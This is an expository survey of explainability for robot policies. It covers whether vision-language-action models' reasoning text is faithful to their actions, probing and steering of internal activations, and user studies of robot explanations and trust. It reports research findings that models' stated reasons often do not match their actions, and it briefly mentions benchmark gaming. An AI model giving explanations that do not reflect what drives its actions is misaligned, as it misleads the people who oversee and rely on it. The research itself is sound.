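One way to restore a readable step is to have the model write text before it moves, such as "The cup is on the counter. Move to the cup and grasp it." *Embodied chain-of-thought*, a method by Zawalski and colleagues, trains a model to do this. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), people could also correct the model's text, and one rewrite per attempt raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The text clearly affected the robot's actions, although some of the gain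 presumably came from what the people knew and the model didn't.

Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) uses "embodied reasoning" in a broader sense, for a model's ability to connect objects and spatial concepts to the real world. In one application, the model writes code that controls a robot. This code does produce the robot's movement, but an engineer can't tell from it why the model generated one line rather than another.

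Ordinary reasoning text has a weaker connection to the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) gives the quantity that engineers minimise when they train such a model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{reason}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

The first term penalises text that differs from the example text, and the second penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. Neither directly measures whether the actions follow from the text, so a model could learn to get both right separately.

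Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that text can improve a model's performance without being faithful. The reason is visible in the way these models work. If $o$ is the observation, $z$ the text and $a$ the action, then

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The last factor also contains the observation, so the network can choose the action from the image and ignore the text. In a fully faithful model, the action would depend on the observation only through the text. Changing only the text therefore tests whether a model is faithful. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a driving model whose text ends in a decision to keep its lane. If someone replaces that decision with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, even though the image still supports keeping the lane.

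### What happened when researchers changed the text

Trinh and colleagues ran this test on DeepThinkVLA. They chose LIBERO-Goal because the image alone doesn't reveal which of the ten tasks to do. Their program replaced the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this change in the instruction, in the model's reasoning text or in both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination:

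| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written by the model, then objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the model for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the text. The correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks, so the text must influence the actions. But success remained 38 points below the normal level, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted. The wrong instruction evidently still affected the actions by a route that bypassed the text, although part of the gap may come from how the researchers inserted the text.

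Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same model with the instruction left intact, and got a different picture. These are the success rates over 100 episodes:

| Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|
| Written by the model | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Stated actions reversed, e.g. "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Removing the text did change 18.6% of the gripper commands, but the changes had no clear relation to the text's content.

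Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the movement of the gripper's fingers. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release something. In these cases, the fingers moved in the intended direction 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the remaining 76.1%. Many of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, since ten steps can be too few for the hand to reach the object, but the opposite movements are less likely to be. After texts that included an intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

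The two experiments conflict less than they appear to in the tables. Trinh and colleagues gave the model a wrong instruction, so only the text still named the right object. With a correct instruction, swapping the objects in the text lowered the score by about 20 points in LIBERO-Goal but only 3 to 6 points in the other three groups of tasks, and a drop that small is easy to miss in 100 episodes. The text seems to matter most when the model can't get the goal from elsewhere. If a DeepThinkVLA robot gets a clear request in a kitchen with one cup in view, its text might describe the scene correctly and still have little to do with why the gripper closed.

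More accurate text doesn't solve this problem. Karnik and colleagues built a second model that estimates whether the first model's text will be correct as it is being written, and steers the choice of words if it probably won't be. This raised the share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate stayed at about 78% over 1,509 episodes.

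The same treatment did change the behaviour of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, as the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow, the planned route slowed towards a stop. On the 300 simulated drives where the unmodified model had strayed furthest from the recorded route, steering the text lowered the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, the fall from 16.2% to 15.3% was not significant. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately for each model. In an extreme case that Trinh and colleagues cite from other researchers' work, when the text and the instruction named different tasks, a model called GraspVLA did the task in the text in 94% of trials and never did the one in the instruction.

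Even in the Alpamayo family, the route depends on more than the text. For 200 scenes, Foutter and colleagues had a person compare the texts of two versions, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The later version often planned a better route even when its text was the same or worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model to produce more consistent text. A program called Pinocchio checks whether the scene description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the route fits both. After training with these checks, the model responded 1.6 times as much to artificially edited scenes with rare events as a leading existing model did. The researchers caution that passing every check is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could choose its route from the image alone and still produce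 consistent text.

### Reading the network's internal values

The alternative is to ignore what the model writes and examine its activations, the numbers inside its layers. The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that researchers train to read one fact from the activations $x$ of a layer:

$$\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$$

Here $\hat{\xi}$ could be the height of the gripper, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to recorded examples. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) applied probes to the 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA to look for facts such as whether one object is on another, whether the gripper has grasped something, and which object the arm should move towards. Planners use the same kind of facts, and the last one amounts to a subgoal. Buurmeijer and colleagues probed four VLAs and found that the state of the robot and its surroundings was generally easier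 to read than the robot's next action.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, probes identified the kind of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, even when the instruction had little effect on the model's behavior. An engineer who finds "drink in the pantry" inside the network would still have to change that value and see whether the robot goes somewhere else.

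### Changing them

Häon and colleagues did the first experiments of this kind on VLAs. Each layer of these networks contains a block that adds up fixed vectors $w_i$:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ of neuron $i$ depends on the input, but the neuron's vector $w_i$ does not. To find out what a neuron represents, the researchers listed the tokens that its vector makes most likely. If the list contained mostly words about slowness, they put the neuron in a "slow" group. They then held the activations of the whole group at a fixed value while the model ran.

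On ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA's arm moved on average 28% further per configuration with a "fast" group of neurons switched on than with a "slow" one. The researchers then tested π0-FAST on a physical UR5 robot arm, after training it on recordings in which the arm carried a toy penguin at different heights and a toy seal at different speeds. Over ten runs per setting, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements. The "high" group, the "fast" group and randomly chosen neurons made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than changing the neurons. In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, and the researchers calculated what the modified model would have done.

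Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to decide how large a change to make. If the probe's reading exceeds a limit $\xi_{\max}$, they add the smallest vector that brings it back:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a layer had only two activations, $W$ was $(3, 4)$, and the probe gave a gripper height of 30 cm when the limit was 20 cm. Then $u = -10 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-1.2, -1.6)$. Adding $u$ to the activations changes the reading by $3 \times (-1.2) + 4 \times (-1.6) = -10$, which brings it to 20 cm. The researchers report that π0.5 kept to such limits better, in simulation and on a physical robot, while still doing its tasks. The method added about 1% to the computation.

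Other recent work learns features with a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) used such features on a physical robot to steer which object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction. *SteerAct* (2026) looks for the single feature whose timing best separates successful runs from failed ones, and uses it to decide when to intervene.

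Features of this kind can omit information that the movement depends on. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the steps of a movement before running them through an autoencoder. The result still captured over 95% of the variation, but when they put it back into the model, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the average no longer distinguished between approaching an object and gripping it. In many other tests, switching off a single feature had no effect, probably because the network stores the same concept in several places.

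### An arm that replays another task

Grant and colleagues also recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and substituted them wholesale while the model processed a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. The effect was much weaker in two of the other VLAs.

The researchers repeated this on a UR10e arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm did the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. Without the insertion, it never did the recorded task instead. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and grasped either nothing or the wrong block.

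The researchers conclude that the action expert stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace, not as "pick up this object". The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because they inserted the activations into the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every step. That comes close to replaying the recorded commands, which would always lead to the old position. Without the insertion, the same arm went to the object's new position. However, other researchers found that slightly moving the objects makes OpenVLA and π0 fail on every LIBERO task, so these models may well rely partly on remembered positions.

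In four of the five models, editing the vision-language part at the positions that hold the instruction restored the goal when there was no instruction, while random edits of the same size did not. So in these models an engineer can find a place inside the network that helps to determine which task the robot does. They would have to find it again for every new model, since the meaning of a neuron's vector can shift between models and between tasks, as Häon and colleagues observed.

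### Layered designs

Engineers can also build such a place into the robot. In a layered design, a language model or vision-language model chooses a subtask, such as "open the refrigerator", and a learned policy carries it out. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), for example, the robot has a fixed set of skills. Each action consists of a skill, the objects it applies to and details such as the grip, and a policy executes the action.

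*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) adds a task model to the upper layer. In one simulated task, the agent must put a wineglass in a dishwasher. The vision-language model first explores the room by choosing skills from a list, and the program accepts a new fact only if an observation supports it. The vision-language model then writes a plan. After each action, the task model updates the state and blocks any words that would form an impossible next action. The dishwasher must be open before the robot can put the glass in, so the vision-language model can't write that action while the dishwasher is closed. The same precondition is the answer to "Why did you open the dishwasher first?"

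*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) uses one module to turn images into named facts and another to plan with them. It predicts each action's result with a simulator instead of written preconditions and effects. The robot could still answer "Why not pick up the cup first?" by running the alternative in the simulator, but it would have no written precondition to cite.

The question "Why this subtask?" can therefore be answered when the task model or the simulator rules out the alternatives. If several subtasks were possible, the reason for choosing one lies inside the language model, and the language model's written justification needs the same test of faithfulness as any other reasoning text.

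The lower layer may also fail to carry out the subtask that the upper layer chose. If the policy is a VLA, its actions may depend mostly on the scene and little on the subtask, as OpenVLA-OFT's did in LIBERO-Object. The engineer can check this by sending a different subtask in the same scene. If the robot opens the refrigerator either way, "I opened it because that was the next step" doesn't explain the action.

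### Should the parts stay separate?

Researchers who study the internals of vision-language-action models (VLAs) make some of the strongest statements in favour of separate components. Häon and colleagues write that the methods for interpreting VLAs "fall far short of classical robotics pipelines", which rest on explicit models of motion and control. Grant and colleagues think there is no principled way to find out why a VLA failed other than watching what it does. After the Tempe crash, investigators could list the label and the predicted path at each moment because the software had computed them separately. A single network might have left them with only sensor data and steering commands.

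The argument for the single network is mainly about what it can do. Nobody has to write down every object and action in advance, and VLAs can take instructions in ordinary language and adapt to new tasks. Their high scores are less impressive than they look, because VLAs trained for LIBERO succeed in over 90% of its standard tests, but even π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% when the objects had moved slightly.

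A defender of the single network can add that the separate parts are often opaque too. A robot with a planner still has a neural network for perception and perhaps another for grasping, and the planner doesn't make either one easier to explain. Probes and steering add little overhead, at least in the version by Buurmeijer and colleagues. Correcting the reasoning text adds more, and made Alpamayo 1.5 about 81% slower.

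When the robot with separate parts missed the bottle in the pantry, the trace showed that the grasping policy had received a position 2 cm off. In a VLA, a probe might give the same wrong position, but the error could be in the probe, or the network might not have used that value to move the arm. To check, the engineer would have to shift the internal value by 2 cm, repeat the grasp and see whether the gripper moved with it. The published experiments have steered height, speed and the choice of object in this way, but they have not traced a robot's failure back to a wrong position.

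## How are a robot's explanations tested, and do they help people?

Suppose the kitchen robot stops at the pantry and tells its owner that it can't pick up a bottle because it can't detect one. An engineer can check whether this is true. But even a true explanation may not help the owner, who might conclude that the camera is broken when the shelf is empty. Researchers therefore need to measure several things, including whether an explanation is true and whether it helps people, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

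### Four measures

| What the researcher measures | A test in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The robot gives the person in the chair as its reason for turning left. Repeat the trip 20 times without the person and 20 times without the lamp. Only removing the person should change the turn. |
| Understanding | Show the owner a new trip without explanations, pause before each turn, and ask what the robot will do next or whether it will fail. |
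| Joint performance | Have the owner and the robot clear the table together, with and without explanations, and record the time and the breakages. |
| Trust that matches reliability | Before each job, let the owner decide whether the robot should do it. Compare the decisions for jobs it can do with those for jobs it can't. |

The last test needs two numbers, because a single trust score can't show whether the trust is justified. Suppose the robot could carry 70 out of 100 trays safely and would drop the other 30. With invented numbers, owners might make these decisions:

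| Explanation | Safe trays they let it carry | Trays they let it drop | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 60 |
| Reassuring | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 66 |
| Informative | 63 of 70 (90%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 87 |

The reassuring explanation raises trust. It also raises the number of right decisions, because the robot usually succeeds. But the owners no longer distinguish between safe and unsafe trays, so the gap between the two percentages falls from 20 points to zero, and the robot drops more than twice as many trays.

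*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot. It also argues that trust should be appropriate for each of a robot's functions as well as for the robot as a whole. For example, an owner might be right to let a robot carry cups but not soup.

At the September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, the planning researchers proposed a different set of four dimensions, which Baier and colleagues list as understanding, trust, satisfaction and formal guarantees. The planning group wanted people to understand a solution well enough to teach it to someone else, apply it to new situations and recognise when it might fail. Its idea of trust included avoiding both over-reliance and under-use.

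Formal guarantees include proof that an explanation is consistent with the planning system. This consistency is close to faithfulness, but it is easier to prove for a planner with a written task model than for a learned policy. The seminar's reinforcement learning group listed faithfulness as a separate measure, along with user performance, which the planning group's four dimensions don't include. The robotics group wanted to measure whether a person needs an explanation at a given moment.

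The first table omits satisfaction because people can be satisfied with a false explanation. Satisfaction still matters in a home, since an owner who finds the explanations tedious may stop listening to them.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, tested several explanations of the same robot. The robot had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a force-sensing glove. It combined two components to choose each action. A symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A touch-based model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. In 31 attempts at each of five bottles, the robot did significantly better with both components than with either alone.

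The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. The other groups also saw either the planner's steps as they happened, the forces on the gripper, both, or, at the end, a text summary of the key actions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from eight possibilities.

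| Explanation | Trust, compared with no explanation | Prediction, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps | Higher ($p = 0.027$) | Better ($p = 0.004$) |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Higher ($p = 0.019$) | Better ($p = 0.002$) |
| Text summary | No significant difference | Better ($p = 0.036$) |

The text summary helped people predict the robot's behavior but didn't make them trust it significantly more. Causal chains had the same result in the StarCraft study. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that summaries are not an effective way to gain trust, but that doesn't make them poor explanations. All the groups saw one success and one failure, so a higher trust rating wasn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, although someone who can predict that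 a robot will fail has good reason to trust it less.

The evidence about trust is also weaker than the evidence about prediction. Five groups form ten pairs, so a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require $p$ to be below $0.05/10 = 0.005$. Only two results in the table meet this threshold, and both concern prediction.

The force display helped least, even though the touch-based model was important to the robot's success. This model outperformed the planner on the bottle that the robot had to pinch open. People who saw only the planner's steps therefore had a useful explanation that left out much of what determined the robot's actions.

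### Helping a robot that is stuck

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied what a person without technical training needs to know to help a robot. Seventy people recruited online watched a simulated robot try to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each attempt failed for one of six reasons, for example because the object was out of reach. Participants had to identify the cause and suggest a solution, first for six failures without any explanation and then for twelve more. For these twelve, one group still received no explanation, and the other four received different amounts of information:

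| Information | If the object was hidden |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because something was hiding it. |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning the area but could not find the object. |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something was hiding it. |

People were better at identifying the cause when the explanation included it than when they got no explanation ($p = 0.0012$) or one that left the cause out ($p = 0.014$). This is unsurprising, since the explanation almost gave them the answer. Suggesting a solution is a better test of whether a person can help. Including the cause led to better solutions than giving no explanation ($p = 0.007$), but the overall effect of this factor was not statistically significant. Das and colleagues recommend combining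 all three kinds of information, especially for faults inside the robot, which people can't see.

In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network trained on failures in the kitchen generated explanations for failures in an office. The explanations helped participants identify causes ($p = 0.00049$), but the improvement in their solutions was not quite significant ($p = 0.060$).

Das and colleagues found no significant difference between the network's explanations and handwritten ones, and concluded that the two were equally effective. The groups were too small to establish this. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

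$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is measured in standard deviations. For 13 people per group this gives 1.1, which is a very large effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller but important one. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the same office scenes. On average, the ten versions produced the correct text 82% of the time, and in a new building the chosen network might do worse than it did in the experiment.

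LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, used videos of a physical robot that had to fetch a screw and place it in a tray called a caddy. An experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it, or put the caddy out of reach. Each of the 186 online participants saw all three failures, each with a different kind of message:

- The basic message was that the robot could not complete its task.
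- The reactive message came after the failure and named the failed step and action. For example, the robot could not pick up a screw because it was not able to detect one.
- The proactive message came as soon as the robot noticed that something it relied on was no longer true, such as the position of the bin. It identified the problem and the step that the robot would be unable to do.

| | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
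|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause, bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause, bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause, caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Average trust, out of 7 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Average confidence in own answer, out of 7 | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |

The reactive message significantly increased trust across the three failures, but it didn't help people identify the cause when the bin had moved. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard it thought the robot had failed to detect screws in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard the basic message. The reactive message was true, but it misled many people, and on average they were more confident in their answers. A worker misled this way might check the camera instead of refilling the bin.

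The study measured how well people understood causes, not how well they could predict the robot's next action. Results on these two measures can differ. In the study of reward bars, explanations improved people's descriptions of an agent but not their predictions.

The proactive message did best on every measure in the table, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred it. It was earlier and more specific than the reactive one, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Either is plausible, since Das and colleagues found that naming the cause helps, and Cruz and colleagues mention an experiment in which earlier explanations led to better understanding.

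All three messages came from templates, which sometimes produced clumsy sentences such as "I could not pick screw". LeMasurier and colleagues planned to compare these messages with text from a language model, which would fix the grammar but might also add a cause the robot had not detected.

### Cars, planners and teams

Goldman ran a larger study of automated driving, which she summarised in the Dagstuhl report by Baier and colleagues. More than 800 people took part in simulated drives online, where software generated notifications about the car's behaviour. The study compared three kinds of information, called plan-next, contrastive and value, and three schedules for presenting them. Goldman reports that notifications can increase understanding and trust, but that age, gender and experience with driver assistance can affect the results.

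The significant increase in both measures was among people over 60 who had experience with automated driving features and no negative attitude towards them beforehand. In her summary, she doesn't give the size of the increase or say whether she chose this subgroup in advance. If a researcher checks many combinations of age, experience and attitude, some are likely to show an effect by chance.

In a more recent experiment, adding explanations to a language model's plans did not significantly change people's trust in the model. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compared the language model with a conventional planner. Trust in the conventional planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 during the experiment, while trust in the language model stayed close to 4. The paper suggests that correct plans may matter more to people than explanations.

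It also suggests that explanations may have revealed the planner's limitations and so helped people adjust their trust. Average trust can't show whether this happened, because it could stay the same if people trusted correct plans more and incorrect plans less. The researchers would have to analyze trust in correct and incorrect plans separately.

Few of these studies required a person and a robot to finish a job together. Cruz and colleagues cite one that did, in which explanations improved trust and performance in a simulated human–robot team. *REX* (2024) examined robots that repair their own plans when something goes wrong. In an online study with 162 people, participants expressed more trust in a robot that repaired its plan and explained the repair, and found it more useful. This doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, since people would presumably also prefer a robot that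 silently solved the problem.

### When explanations cause over-reliance

An owner over-relies on a robot if they let it do a job it will get wrong. Explanations can increase over-reliance by giving people the impression that the robot has thought the job through.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from studies of chatbots. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. The reassuring explanation in the tray example follows the same pattern. In another study the paper cites, people who saw a single response considered it equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful, so a trust rating can't replace a test of faithfulness.

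These results may not apply fully to robots. A person who asks a chatbot a difficult question may never learn that the answer was wrong, whereas the owner of a kitchen robot can see whether it brought the right bottle. Such feedback should correct some misplaced trust over time, but it comes too late if the robot's first visible mistake is to drop a tray of glasses. It also doesn't show whether the robot's stated reason was true.

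In the chatbot research, people also relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies they could notice. A robot could similarly show the camera image it based its answer on. If it reported that the shelf was empty but the image showed a full one, the owner would have a reason to doubt it. An experiment would need to test whether owners would look at the image often enough for this to help.

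### Why the evidence is limited

Edmonds, Das, LeMasurier and their colleagues all showed people recordings. Recordings make experiments cheap and ensure that everyone in a group sees the same failure, but they remove much of what makes robots difficult to deal with. A viewer can't walk over to the screw bin and look inside, and doesn't have to stand near a moving arm. In Das's experiments, participants suggested solutions but never carried them out. Someone who correctly suggests moving an object closer might still put it somewhere the robot can't reach.

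In-person experiments with robots tend to be smaller than online ones. *REX* followed its online study with an in-person one of 24 people. It found that a robot should repair and explain its plans differently depending on the type of risk, such as safety or privacy, and its severity. People can ignore these risks more easily in a video than in person.

Most of the studies also measure people's opinions of an explanation. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three conditions using questionnaires about trust and satisfaction. The paper highlights four questions on which one condition scored better than another:

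| Question | $p$ before correction | $p$ after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Was the explanation complete? | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| Was it detailed enough? | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| Did the robot provide appropriate information? | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| Was the robot dependable? | 0.047 | 0.134 |

Only the first difference remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the differences on the two trust questions do not. A person can also find an explanation complete but be unable to predict where the robot will go. Tambwekar and Gombolay found a similar mismatch between text and decision trees.

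Short exposure is another problem. Participants in the medicine-bottle study saw explanations for two attempts, and those in LeMasurier's study typically finished in 25 minutes. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that an explanation's effect on trust diminished after several trials, and eventually people who had received an explanation trusted the robot as much as those who had not. A household robot might work for years, so an effect that disappears within one experiment may have little practical value. An explanation of a rare failure could still be useful after years, but testing this would require a study long enough for such a failure to occur.

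Rosenthal and Carter also found changes in people's trust that did not show up in their survey answers. The researchers detected these changes with a dual task, in which a person supervises the robot while doing something else. A person who stops checking on the robot presumably trusts it more, whatever they answer on the survey.

Results are hard to compare between fields because planning researchers have tested explanations on warehouse and delivery problems, while reinforcement learning researchers have often used video games, and each study tends to have its own questions and scores. The evaluation group at Dagstuhl proposed a shared set of tools, the "xAI gym", that would include standard tasks, agents, situations that call for an explanation, reference data and questionnaires. The group also recommended clearer standards for experiments and pointed to psychologists' practice of registering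 their plans in advance, which would make it harder to present a chance result in one subgroup as the main finding.

To compare the fields fairly, such a benchmark would need tasks that both a planner and a learned policy can do. For example, either could control a robot that fetches drinks, and people could predict the robot's next move in the same 20 situations. The questions would have to be about the robot's behaviour, because questions about preconditions would favour people who had seen a planner's explanation, and questions about rewards would favour those who had seen reward bars.

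The evaluation group worried that researchers would treat the xAI gym as a competition for high scores. A developer could raise the prediction score by training the program to reveal the answers for the 20 situations, and the owner would still not know what the robot would do in a new one.
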